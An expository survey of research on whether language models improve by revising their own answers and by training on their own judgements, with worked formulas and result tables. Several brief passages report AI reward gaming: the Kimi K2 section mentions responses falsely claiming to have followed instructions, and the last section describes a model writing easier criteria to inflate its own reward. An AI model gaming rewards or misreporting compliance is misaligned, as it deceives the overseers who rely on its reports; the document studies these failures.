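Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They found that models often became less accurate on reasoning problems when they revised without outside feedback. They also objected that some earlier studies had used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, which a real user can't do. They argued that a method that calls the model several times should be compared with asking the question several times and taking the most common answer.

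The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest, because a first draft of a dialogue reply can usually be improved, while revising a correct sum can only make it worse. But revision doesn't always help on open-ended tasks either. *RefineBench* (2025) used checklists to grade answers to 1,000 problems from 11 fields. Most models gained little from five rounds of revising on their own, but improved a great deal when given feedback. So they could revise their answers but couldn't identify what needed revising. Reasoning models tended to keep fixing aspects they had already dealt with.

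### Mended and spoiled answers

Suppose a model has an initial accuracy of A. Revision mends a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share d of its right ones. Its accuracy becomes

A(1 − d) + (1 − A)r

Revision therefore helps only if (1 − A)r is greater than Ad, or equivalently if

r / d > A / (1 − A)

If a model is right 35 per cent of the time, revision leaves its accuracy unchanged when r, the share of wrong answers it corrects, is about half of d, the share of right answers it spoils. For a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, r must be nine times d, so if it corrects 20 per cent of its errors, it loses accuracy when it spoils more than about 2 per cent of its right answers.

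The formula also shows why it is unfair to use the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. The program then never revises a right answer, so d is zero and accuracy can't fall, even if every revision is a random guess.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) counted how many wrong answers five models corrected and how many right answers they spoiled. The table shows r and d calculated from some of these counts. In logical satisfiability (SAT) problems, the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula is true. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert-level questions.

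| Model | Task | Accuracy before (%) | r (%) | d (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | SAT | 34.6 | 49.7 | 6.1 | 65.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0 | 19.6 | 37.9 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | HLE, multiple choice | 13.5 | 17.3 | 63.0 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HLE, multiple choice | 34.2 | 16.0 | 27.3 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | BBEH, short answers | 80.9 | 9.4 | 0.5 | 82.3 |

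Mistral and Haiku had almost the same accuracy before revising. Mistral corrected 32.5% of its answers and changed 2.1% from right to wrong, so its accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points. Haiku corrected 12.75% but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell by half a point.

On HLE, DeepSeek changed nearly two thirds of its right answers to wrong ones and still gained 6.5 points, because so few of its original answers were right. The revisions look more like new attempts than corrections. If each revision were a fresh attempt with accuracy q, then r would equal q and d would equal 1 − q, so the two would add up to 100 per cent. Differences in difficulty between questions would lower the total somewhat. DeepSeek's r and d add up to 80 per cent, and Haiku's add up to 90 per cent on the same questions.

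### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Stav and colleagues chose tasks where they thought revision had a good chance of helping. They used SAT, BBEH, HLE and three word games. For SAT and the games, the model saw the task and its own answer and wrote a revised answer in one step. For BBEH and HLE, it wrote a separate critique first. All models ran at temperature zero.

Revision raised the score in 31 of 35 combinations of model and task, counting BBEH's two formats as separate tasks, and 19 of the gains were statistically significant. The gains were largest and most consistent on SAT. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1 answers in 100 from right to wrong.

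Finding a solution to a SAT problem can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. To see whether this difference explains the gains more generally, the researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate the 23 kinds of task in BBEH from 1 to 100, both for how easy they are to verify and for how much reasoning they need. Across tasks, the average gain across models had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the verifiability ratings and 0.54 with the reasoning ratings.

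Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues, gained 16.2 points. Counting objects, which needs little reasoning but is easy to check, gained 10.1. Recommending films, which was rated low on both reasoning and verifiability, lost 4.3 points. The pattern has exceptions, such as a task about geometric shapes that needs a lot of reasoning but lost 2.1 points. The pattern is also weaker for individual models, where the correlation between gains and verifiability ranged from 0.13 to 0.68, partly because averaging over models removes noise.

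Some of the gain on SAT may come from the revision prompt's instructions for checking each clause one by one. The first prompt only included the requirement that the assignment satisfy every clause. Adding the same checking instructions to it might have achieved part of the gain without a second call.

Revision can fail even when answers are easy to check. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24, and anyone can check a solution in seconds. Wan and colleagues ran one round of Self-Refine on this game with four models. All figures in the table are percentages of the full set of problems.

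| Model | Right before | Mended | Spoiled | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.8 | 11.2 | 24.5 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 27.6 | 11.2 | 33.7 |
| o3-mini | 86.7 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7 | 5.1 | 37.8 | 52.0 |

Only GPT-4o improved, and it started with the fewest correct answers that revision could spoil. The score of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell by nearly a third of the total. Some of these losses may be due to formatting errors. A related method that uses a checklist took o3-mini from 86.7 per cent to zero on the same problems, and a loss of arithmetic ability is unlikely to explain that drop.

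### Strong models and needless changes

The strongest models in Stav and colleagues' study gained little from revision. The Gemini Pro models improved by 1.4 points on BBEH's short-answer questions, 1.1 on its multiple-choice questions and 1.2 on HLE. They already answered more than 80 per cent of BBEH questions correctly, but they got about two thirds of HLE questions wrong, so limited room for improvement can't fully explain the small gains. Stav and colleagues suggest that such models may already correct themselves while they reason, which would leave less for a separate revision to fix. That fits Tsui's finding in *Self-Correction Bench* that reasoning models had little or no blind spot for errors in their own text.

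In the word game Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to several target words and away from the others. A clue is rarely right or wrong, so the model has no clear reason to keep its first one. When revising, Haiku changed its clue 98.7 per cent of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues propose treating such a high rate of change as a sign that the revision prompt needs work. However, frequent changes don't always lower the score. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85 per cent of its clues, and its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29.

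Small differences in the game scores may not come from revision. Mistral's Wordle score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 even though its revision rate was 0.0 per cent.

### Spending the same effort on new attempts

Stav and colleagues compared a single answer with an answer that had taken one or two further calls. They didn't test how well the model would have done if it had used those calls simply to answer again, which is the comparison Huang and colleagues had asked for.

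Mirzaei made that comparison for small Qwen2.5 models on two maths benchmarks, with 150 questions from each. Each model answered every question 16 times, which showed how the accuracy of a majority vote rises with more attempts, and therefore more tokens. Self-Refine ran three rounds of critique and revision, or seven calls in total. Mirzaei then looked up the accuracy of a majority vote that used the same number of tokens.

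| Model size | Test | One attempt (%) | Self-Refine (%) | Majority vote at equal cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| 3B | GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| 3B | MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7B | GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| 7B | MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

In five of the six settings, Self-Refine was exactly as accurate as a single attempt, although it used about five or six times as many tokens. Either the revisions left the final answers unchanged, or they corrected as many answers as they made wrong. Majority voting was more accurate in every setting, and three of the differences remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Mirzaei counted only the tokens the model wrote. Also counting those it read would make Self-Refine look worse, because the model rereads the earlier text in each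 round.

Just to match the vote with the 7B model on MATH-500, revision would therefore have to correct more answers than it spoils, by a margin of more than six in every 100.

Bilal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a method that generates four answers, revises each until the text stops changing, then uses the remaining computation to generate new answers and takes a majority vote. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and equal computation, the method matched a plain majority vote on three of five competition maths benchmarks. On the other two, the plain vote was better by up to 7.3 points, because revision used so much of the computation that the mixed method collected only about a sixth as many votes.

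The researchers also calculated the *net repair* for each combination of model and benchmark, which is the share of revisions that correct an answer minus the share that spoil one, or (1 − A)r − Ad in the notation above. Net repair correlated with the mixed method's advantage over the plain vote at 0.76. The mixed method was 1.3 points better on average when net repair was above 0.25 per cent, and the plain vote was 8.7 points better when net repair was negative.

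Revision sometimes helped by fixing an answer's format rather than its reasoning. With Gemma 4, the mixed method won by 7.0 and 14.5 points in two settings because revision put answers into the required box. Only 37 to 41 per cent of the first answers were boxed, compared with 98 to 100 per cent of the revised ones. A clearer format instruction might have had the same effect.

Revision has a speed advantage because much of a revised solution repeats the old one, and a program can check many repeated tokens in a single pass instead of generating them one by one. On one graphics card, the mixed method took a median of 78.5 seconds per problem and the plain vote took 176.5, with the same accuracy on a subset of MATH-500.

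A majority vote also needs answers that can match, and two letters to a landlord will almost never be identical. For open-ended writing, the fair alternative to revision is to write several drafts and have a judge choose one, which runs into the difficulty models have in choosing among their own answers. The results for maths therefore don't settle whether revision is worthwhile for an essay, though *RefineBench* gives little reason for optimism about unaided revision.

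### Judging a critique by the correction it produces

Many benchmarks score critiques only by their verdict, so a critique of a wrong answer counts as good if it ends in "incorrect". In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people rate critiques from one such benchmark. The raters found 68 per cent of critiques with the right verdict to be of high quality, compared with 78 per cent of those with the wrong verdict, so a correct verdict was not a sign of a useful critique in that sample.

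*RealCritic* instead scores a critique by whether the corrected answer that follows it is right. The model reads a question and a solution, then writes a critique and a corrected solution. The benchmark covers eight sets of maths, science and general reasoning questions. In one test the models corrected their own solutions, and in another they corrected a fixed set of other models' solutions, about half of which were right.

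| Model | Answering directly (%) | After correcting its own solutions (%) | After correcting other models' solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

Five of the six models did worse after criticising their own work. The exception was o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, but its scores before self-critique look suspiciously low. It got 20.1 per cent on a set of college maths questions, where every other model got at least 40, and rose to 44.1 per cent after self-critique. The critique round may have recovered answers that the model already had but failed to present properly. On two sets of science questions, o1-mini lost 23 and 28 points after self-critique.

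Tang and colleagues compare the last column with 50 per cent, the score for leaving every solution unchanged, and by that standard all six models improved the solutions. But four of the models would have scored higher by ignoring the supplied solution and answering the question themselves. This shows a weakness in the scoring method, since a model can write a useless critique, solve the problem from scratch and get full marks. Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage this, but a correct revision still reflects skill at solving problems as well as at criticism.

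Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, made the critic's job much easier by showing it the correct answer. Eight open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answered maths and reasoning questions. When a model got a question wrong, it saw its own reasoning alongside the correct answer and wrote itself a hint, which was not allowed to contain the answer. The model then tried the question again with only the hint to help.

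Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, and that may overstate the value of the hints. The models retried only questions they had got wrong, so they couldn't turn right answers into wrong ones, and the results weren't compared with a second attempt without a hint. Many hints were too general or contradicted themselves. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and the longest often repeated fragments of reasoning or continued writing the question.

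The researchers argue that a model that can't explain its error when given the answer is unlikely to explain it without the answer. That seems reasonable for models of this size, but the test is harder than ordinary revision in one way, because the model couldn't see its first solution on the second attempt. A hint such as "you forgot the discount" therefore had nothing to refer to.

Forcing critiques into a fixed form doesn't seem to help small models either. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, had Qwen3-8B retry questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. After each failure, the model either wrote a free critique or filled in a form with one of five error types and a rule for next time. Accuracy was 50 per cent with free critiques and 38 per cent with the form, a difference just short of statistical significance on 100 questions. In 96 of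 100 first diagnoses, the model chose "formatting mismatch", and it often repeated that diagnosis until it ran out of attempts. Here the program used the correct answer to decide when to retry, so the failure was in diagnosing errors rather than detecting them.

Wan and colleagues' method, Self-Thought, leaves out the critique. The model describes the problem in general terms, listing the variables, the constraints and the kind of solution required, then uses that description to solve the problem again. On the Game of 24, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 38.8 to 87.8 per cent. It changed 2 per cent of answers from right to wrong, compared with 24.5 per cent for Self-Refine. Across five tasks, average accuracy rose from 34 to 51 per cent for GPT-4o and from 69 to 72 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

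Self-Thought also generally matched or beat a majority vote, but the vote used only about half as many calls, because the researchers sampled one answer per revision round and each round takes two calls. The result still suggests that reexamining the problem can be more useful than reexamining the answer.

### What contrast adds to revision

*Self-Contrast* starts from the idea that a model may notice differences between two solutions more easily than it finds the error in one. It first examined ordinary revision by GPT-3.5 on school maths. The model corrected 48 wrong answers, made 52 correct ones wrong and left 269 wrong, so r was only 15 per cent. The model then evaluated the same answers several times. For the answers that stayed wrong, its evaluations repeatedly called for no change in 53.5 per cent of cases, and in another 45.3 per cent its criticisms changed from one evaluation to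 the next.

The method replaces this direct evaluation with four steps:

1. The model writes several prompts for the same request, each with a different approach or role, and answers all of them.
2. A program groups similar answers and keeps one from each group.
3. The model compares the remaining answers in pairs, explains where and why they differ, and turns the differences into a checklist.
4. It revises all the answers with the help of the checklist until they agree.

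In one example, a Chinese sentence literally means that a plan was executed by shooting. One prompt led to the translation "shot to death" and another to "This plan was axed". The model generated an instruction from this difference, which was to look for metaphors in the original. A critique of "shot to death" alone could easily have missed the problem, because the translation is accurate word for word.

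With GPT-3.5 on school maths, Self-Contrast reached 84.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.8 per cent for ordinary revision. It cut the number of correct answers that became wrong after revision from 52 to 11, and the number of wrong answers that stayed wrong from 269 to 186.

Unlike most studies of the period, this one also included a majority vote with a similar number of calls: eight, against an average of 7.8 for Self-Contrast. The vote scored 83.5 per cent, only 0.9 points behind Self-Contrast. On a second maths benchmark, Self-Contrast had a larger lead, 89.0 to 84.6. Across five models and two benchmarks, it scored higher than the vote in eight of ten comparisons and slightly lower in the two with Llama 2 7B, the smallest model.

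The vote was probably weaker than it should have been, because all methods ran at a temperature of 0.2 (Mirzaei used 0.7). Repeated answers at 0.2 are very similar, so voting among them adds little. Self-Contrast got its variety from the different prompts. When the researchers removed those prompts and contrasted ordinary samples, accuracy reached at most 81.8 per cent, below the vote. They didn't report a vote among the answers to the different prompts, so some of the method's success may come from variety rather than contrast.

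Making the differences explicit does seem to matter, though. GPT-3.5 scored 76.6 per cent with a single attempt, 76.3 per cent when it chose from eight of its own answers, and 75.8 per cent when it reflected on all eight and wrote a new one. Leaving the checklist out of Self-Contrast lowered the maths score by 3.5 points.

Mirzaei confirmed that simple selection is also weak on newer models. With the same eight answers, choosing the most common one scored higher than letting the model pick, by 11.3 points for the 1.5B model on MATH-500 and 17.3 points for the 3B model, but by only 1.3 points for the 7B model. The 1.5B model picked the first answer in the list about three quarters of the time.

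Contrast also depends on what the two answers get wrong. On 200 school maths problems, the researchers gave the model different starting solutions and measured how often it ended up with the right answer:

| Starting point | Right after revision (%) |
|---|---|
| One wrong solution, evaluated directly | 70.1 |
| Two wrong solutions with similar errors | 70.9 |
| Two wrong solutions with different errors | 75.5 |
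| One right and one wrong solution | 83.6 |

Comparing two wrong answers can help a model find the errors only if the errors differ. Contrast is therefore of limited use against a firmly held false belief, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

The 70.1 per cent is much higher than the 15 per cent of errors that the model fixed in ordinary revision, but the problems behind it were not limited to ones the model had failed. The model normally solves about three quarters of problems of this type, so it may often have ignored the wrong solution and started again.

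*Large Language Models are Contrastive Reasoners* (Yao, 2024) uses contrast much more simply, by adding one sentence to the question: "Let's give a correct and a wrong answer." The model writes both answers in one response, and a follow-up prompt extracts the correct one. GPT-4's score on school maths rose from 35.9 to 88.8 per cent, but the lower figure comes from a prompt that made the model state a number immediately, with no working. The instruction to think step by step is a more useful baseline.

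| Test | Immediate answer (%) | Correct and wrong answer (%) | Step by step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 35.9 | 88.8 | 90.9 |
| Multiple-choice algebra (AQUA-RAT) | 41.3 | 62.2 | 70.1 |
| General knowledge reasoning (StrategyQA) | 64.8 | 73.4 | 69.8 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 82.9 | 83.5 | 78.3 |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 5.0 | 23.4 | 90.2 |

On maths, most of the gain probably comes from writing out the working, which the contrastive prompt also encourages. On tasks made up of a series of small steps, such as the last-letters task, the contrastive prompt works poorly compared with going through the steps. On the two common-sense tests, it did better than step-by-step reasoning, which sometimes led the model to abandon a good first answer.

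Yao also tested the prompt without its second half. "Let's give a correct answer" scored 75.9 per cent on school maths, 12.9 points lower than the full prompt, but 71.7 per cent on the multiple-choice algebra, 9.5 points higher. This may be because multiple-choice options already supply wrong answers to compare.

With this prompt, the model can also swap the labels and present the right answer as the wrong one. This happened in 23 of 120 failures that Yao examined, usually on yes-or-no questions. In another 91, both answers were wrong. No one appears to have directly retested this prompt or Self-Contrast on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which already compare alternatives before they answer.

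## Training a model on its own contrasts and grades

Revising an answer can improve only that answer. The model's weights stay the same, so it may repeat the mistake on the next request. Training the model on its own judgements updates the weights, which can improve later answers too.

There are two common ways to turn a judgement into an update. The first is preference optimisation, in which the judge labels one of two responses as better and the model trains on the pair. The usual method is DPO. Its loss for a pair is the DLMA formula without the score R, −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is again how far training has shifted the log-probabilities towards the preferred response and β is often 0.1. Each pair's update is weighted by σ(−βΔ), which is 0.5 at the start and, with β at 0.1, falls to 0.12 once Δ reaches 20. If a pair has the wrong label, other pairs may drive its Δ down to −20, which raises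 its weight to 0.88. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs that conflict with the rest of the data, including mislabelled ones.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, each response gets a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward responses more probable. The reward can come from a program that checks answers, from a judge, or from a reward model trained on preference pairs. Many recent systems have the model write several responses to one prompt and subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 then become +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and training makes the first two responses more probable and the last two less probable. If all four rewards are equal, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from them. Most versions also penalise the model for moving too far from its original probabilities.

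Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) used model-generated feedback in two stages of training. First, the model criticised and revised its own replies according to written principles, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. Then it wrote two replies to each prompt, and a model chose the one that better fitted a principle, such as being less harmful. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. In each round of Self-Rewarding Language Models (Yuan and colleagues, 2024), the model writes responses, grades them and trains on the resulting preference pairs with DPO. The trained model then grades the data for the next round.

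### Labelling a pair by how it was made

The two replies in an AI-labelled pair come from the same prompt, so they are often about equally good. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user wants to make a damaging claim about someone and both of the model's replies go along with it. The judge still gave one of them a 0.577 chance of being better, a wider margin than in about 60 per cent of its pairs.

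RLCD sets up the difference between two responses before the model writes them. A program adds a short description just before the assistant's reply, and the good and bad versions may differ only in the words "harmless" and "harmful". The model writes one response to each prompt, and RLCD automatically labels the response to the good prompt as preferred. Given the damaging claim, the model warned under the good prompt that it was probably false and could have serious consequences, but responded with encouragement under the bad prompt.

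The two prompts should differ as much as possible in the quality the researchers want and as little as possible in everything else. Otherwise the preference model may learn an accidental difference, such as length or tone. Yang and colleagues found that keeping everything else similar mattered more in practice, since even a small change of wording separated the responses well.

The method leaves out hard cases to get more accurate labels. Suppose a judge labels 100 nearly equal pairs and gets 55 right. The 45 wrong labels cancel 45 of the right ones, leaving a net of 10 correct labels. If a construction rule labels 100 easier pairs and gets 90 right, the net is 80. An easy pair teaches the model less about fine distinctions, but a hard pair may teach it nothing if its label is unreliable.

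Human raters compared models trained on the two kinds of data. The trained model was always LLaMA-7B, and the model that generated the data had either 7 or 30 billion parameters. In the table, RLCD's score comes first in each pair, and the two scores add up to 9, so 4.5 each is a tie.

| RLCD compared with | Quality | 7B generator | 30B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-labelled pairs | Harmlessness | 5.62 to 3.38 | 4.71 to 4.29 |
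| AI-labelled pairs | Helpfulness | 5.88 to 3.12 | 4.51 to 4.49 |
| AI-labelled pairs | Story outlines | 5.97 to 3.03 | 4.76 to 4.24 |
| Good responses alone | Harmlessness | 4.51 to 4.49 | 4.80 to 4.20 |
| Good responses alone | Helpfulness | 5.73 to 3.27 | 5.72 to 3.28 |

RLCD was well ahead of AI labelling on all three tasks with the small generator, but its lead almost vanished with the larger one. The last two rows test whether the bad response is needed. For harmlessness with the 7B generator, imitating the good responses worked just as well, so the contrast seems to have contributed little there, but it mattered a lot for helpfulness.

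Another experiment shows that label quality explains much of the narrowing. The researchers kept RLCD's response pairs but replaced its labels, which are based on which prompt produced each response, with the model's own judgements. When GPT-4 compared the resulting models on harmlessness, those trained on the original labels won 86.0 per cent of comparisons at 7B but only 54.6 per cent at 30B. For story outlines at 30B, the model trained on the judgements won 63.6 per cent. The larger model judged well enough that its labels were about as useful as the prompt-based ones.

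Even RLCD's labels were far from perfect. On 2,000 pairs that people had labelled for harmlessness, its preference model agreed with them 52.4 per cent of the time with the 7B generator and 55.9 per cent with the 30B one. The models trained on AI labels agreed 35.6 and 45.7 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The 30B judge dates from 2023. If the trend continues, building pairs from opposed prompts should be less valuable with today's much stronger judges, because they can label close pairs that a weak judge would get wrong. Close pairs are also the ones a strong model needs to train on, since it rarely makes crude mistakes. This extrapolates from two model sizes, and the evidence discussed next only partly supports it.

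### Other ways to make a good and a bad response

Anything that makes one response better than another can produce a preference pair without a judge. In *PopAlign*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared six such contrasts. They used GPT-4 and PairRM, a model trained to compare responses, to check how often the supposedly better response was better in a sample of 200.

| Source of the contrast | GPT-4 agreed (%) | PairRM agreed (%) |
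|---|---|---|
| The model plans a good or a bad response before writing it | 91.5 | 85.5 |
| A 34B model and a 6B model of the same family | 88.0 | 73.0 |
| A higher-ranked and a lower-ranked model of similar size | 84.0 | 65.5 |
| Good or bad examples in the prompt | 76.5 | 65.5 |
| Opposed descriptions, as in RLCD | 75.5 | 56.5 |
| A revision and the draft it replaced | 55.5 | 50.5 |

Planning first worked best, probably because the model could identify what would make a response to each request good or bad. A fixed phrase such as "unhelpful" tends to produce the same kind of bad response every time. Revision was barely better than chance. When the first draft was already good, asking for improvement mostly added unnecessary detail, so labelling every revision as better would train the model to be long-winded.

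When the researchers trained the student on one contrast at a time, pairs from higher- and lower-ranked models made it the most harmless, even though two other contrasts had more accurate labels. Revision pairs improved harmlessness but did little for helpfulness. Training on all six contrasts together gave the best results on two general benchmarks.

*PopAlign* also compared RLCD with AI labelling, using a 34B chat model to generate the data and a 6B model as the student. GPT compared each trained student with the student trained on all six contrasts, so a score of 50 per cent is a tie.

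| Training data | Harmlessness (%) | Helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 36.0 |
| AI-labelled pairs | 49.5 | 34.5 |
| RLCD | 35.9 | 47.2 |

AI labelling beat RLCD on harmlessness, as one might expect with a stronger judge. But the first row shows that AI-labelled pairs hardly affected the student on either measure, while RLCD made it more helpful and less harmless. A preference model trained on the AI-labelled data was right on only 53.2 per cent of test pairs, compared with 62.3 per cent for RLCD. So a 34B judge in 2024 still provided little useful signal when comparing two responses to the same prompt, and RLCD's clearer contrast had a larger but not always beneficial effect.

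### Icon² and the choice of instructions

Icon² (September 2025) replaces opposed prompts with direct changes to the model's activations. It also lets the model write the instructions it will train on and then selects from them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ICON²*, use four steps:

1. The model reads 1,024 instructions under opposed system prompts, such as "You are an honest assistant" and "You are a dishonest assistant". In each layer, the researchers subtract one set of activations from the other and find the main direction of the differences. They do this for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and a general standard.
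2. The model receives only the marker that opens a user's turn and fills in a plausible request. Repeating this gives a million instructions.
3. A program measures how closely each instruction's activations line up with the four directions and takes the highest of the four scores. The 100,000 instructions with the best scores remain.
4. The model answers each instruction twice. The program adds the matching direction to the activations for the preferred response and subtracts a smaller amount of it for the rejected one.

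Selecting instructions by score helped a little. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 20,000 instructions from each of several sources, chosen either at random or by score. They measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with its own.

| Source of instructions | Random choice (%) | Selected by score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, an earlier generated set | 11.1 | 11.6 |
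| Manually collected | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| Tülu 2, a public training set | 15.7 | 16.8 |
| Written by the model itself | 17.1 | 18.0 |

Selecting instructions added 0.5 to 1.1 points. Where the instructions came from mattered more, since randomly chosen instructions from the model itself beat selected ones from any other source.

Preference training with Icon² on the full 100,000 instructions raised the win rate from 5.6 to 23.2 per cent. A version of Self-Rewarding reached 16.0 per cent, and training on pairs made by revising a draft reached 18.4 per cent. The advantage of Icon² was much smaller on other models. With 10,000 selected instructions, it beat the revision method by 0.4 points on Qwen2.5 3B and 0.3 points on Qwen2.5 14B.

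The study also tested the simpler option of generating the two responses under opposed system prompts, and this failed almost completely:

| Training data | Llama 3 8B (%) | Qwen2 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.59 | 9.95 |
| Pairs from opposed system prompts | 5.90 | 9.75 |
| Pairs from changed activations | 16.07 | 17.24 |

After 100 training steps, both models could already tell the preferred response from the rejected one at least 97 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues think the models had learned superficial signs, such as polite phrases in one response and curtness in the other. Once a model separates nearly every pair by tone, Δ in the DPO formula is large and the update is close to zero, so further training teaches the model little about quality.

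This seems to contradict RLCD, which also used opposed prompts. The wording of the prompts may explain part of the difference. RLCD's two prompts could differ by a single word, whereas the general system prompts in *ICON²* contain long lists of opposite qualities, and the bad one permits answers that are "boring" or "fabricated". The starting models also differed. RLCD trained a model that had not been trained as an assistant, so even a crude contrast could teach it something, while the models in *ICON²* had already learned to follow instructions.

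Chen and colleagues kept their contrast small. They used an external reward model to measure how often the preferred response scored higher than the rejected one. It did so in 99.8 per cent of pairs with a strong negative change, and in 93.5 per cent with a change a tenth as strong. They chose the weaker change, accepting a few wrong labels so that the rejected responses would be nearly good. RLCD, which used weaker models, accepted a larger gap between responses to get more accurate labels.

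### Kimi K2 as its own critic

By 2025, self-judgement had become part of training at the largest scale. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used it to train a model with about a trillion parameters. K2 judged its own responses to creative writing tasks and open-ended questions, because programs could not check these to provide rewards as they could for maths and code.

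K2 first learned to judge responses by training on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it wrote several responses to a prompt and then, acting as critic, ranked them through pairwise comparisons. The critic used three kinds of rubric. One set out the general values Moonshot wanted, another targeted known ways of gaming the reward, and human annotators wrote the third for particular kinds of instruction. Unless a criterion was mandatory, the critic could weigh it against its own judgement of quality.

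A critic that never changes can fall behind the model it judges, so Moonshot kept updating its critic with K2's latest responses to tasks with checkable answers. If the critic prefers a wrong solution to a right one, the known answer reveals the mistake. Moonshot hoped that correcting the critic on maths and code would also make it better at judging essays.

That hope is the weak point, because a correct answer to a maths problem contains no information about whether a metaphor works, even though checking a proof and judging a poem both require careful reading. K2 won 85.0 per cent of creative-writing comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, while the best of the six other models in the report's comparison won 72.8 per cent. All of K2's training contributed to that result, so we can't tell from it how much the self-critique reward added.

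For instruction-following tasks, Moonshot also used a separate check to look for responses that claimed to have followed the instructions without doing so. Training against Rubric-ARM had produced similar claims of compliance.

### A critic that improves with the model

In *AudioRSI*, Fan, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the critic should keep changing. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that can process sound, to reason about recordings and answer multiple-choice questions.

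For each question about a recording, the model writes eight responses, each with reasoning and an answer. A copy of the model then listens to the recording and compares the responses in pairs. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and each response's critique reward is its average score against the other seven. The program adds this to a reward for the correct answer and the right format.

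The critique reward matters most when all eight answers are correct. A reward for correctness alone would score them all the same, and the model would learn nothing from the question. The critic can still score reasoning that matches the recording above a lucky guess. A correct answer earns 1 point and the critique adds at most 1, so a wrong answer that wins every comparison can only tie with a correct one that loses them all.

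Every 200 steps, the current model replaces the critic if its accuracy on a batch of training questions hasn't dropped. The ablation varied this schedule and the source of the judgements. The scores are from MMAU test-mini, a benchmark of audio questions.

| Training reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers and format only | 74.6 |
| With a frozen external judge | 75.1 |
| With a self-critic replaced every 50 steps | 74.6 |
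| Every 100 steps | 75.6 |
| Every 200 steps | 76.1 |
| Every 500 steps | 76.0 |
| Every 1,000 steps | 75.1 |

The refreshed critic did best, but it beat the frozen judge by one point and training without a judge by 1.5 points. The frozen judge was also a different model, so a fairer test of refreshing is to compare the rows for 200 and 1,000 steps, which also differ by one point. Replacing the critic every 50 steps removed the benefit, perhaps because the standard changed before the model could adapt to it.

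Fan and colleagues ran each version once and chose the 200-step schedule on the same benchmark, so chance could account for some of this result. Results on three other benchmarks are more reliable because the schedule was already fixed. On those, models trained with self-critique scored 0.4, 1.4 and 3.1 points higher than models trained with only the reward for correct answers.

Self-critique had a much larger effect on the writing. Phrases that explicitly justify a conclusion appeared in 22.2 per cent of the reasoning samples, compared with 3.5 per cent without self-critique. GPT-4o Audio chose the new reasoning about three times out of four. Both results could partly reflect a bias towards reasoning that sounds explicit. Three people checked the critic's judgement in four cases and agreed with it each time, but four cases are too few to settle the question.

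This critic can check the reasoning against the recording. If the reasoning mentions a doorbell, for example, the critic can check whether the recording contains one. Most self-critics have nothing comparable to check against, as when a model judges its own memory of a historical fact.

### How a self-made reward goes wrong

A model that writes its own criteria can raise its reward by writing easier ones. If the only criterion is "answers in English", nearly every response gets full marks. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write a rubric and then an answer. A separately trained verifier checked the answer against both that rubric and a reference rubric from existing data. To discourage short, trivial lists, the researchers added a reward that was highest for ten criteria and fell to zero at five or fifteen.

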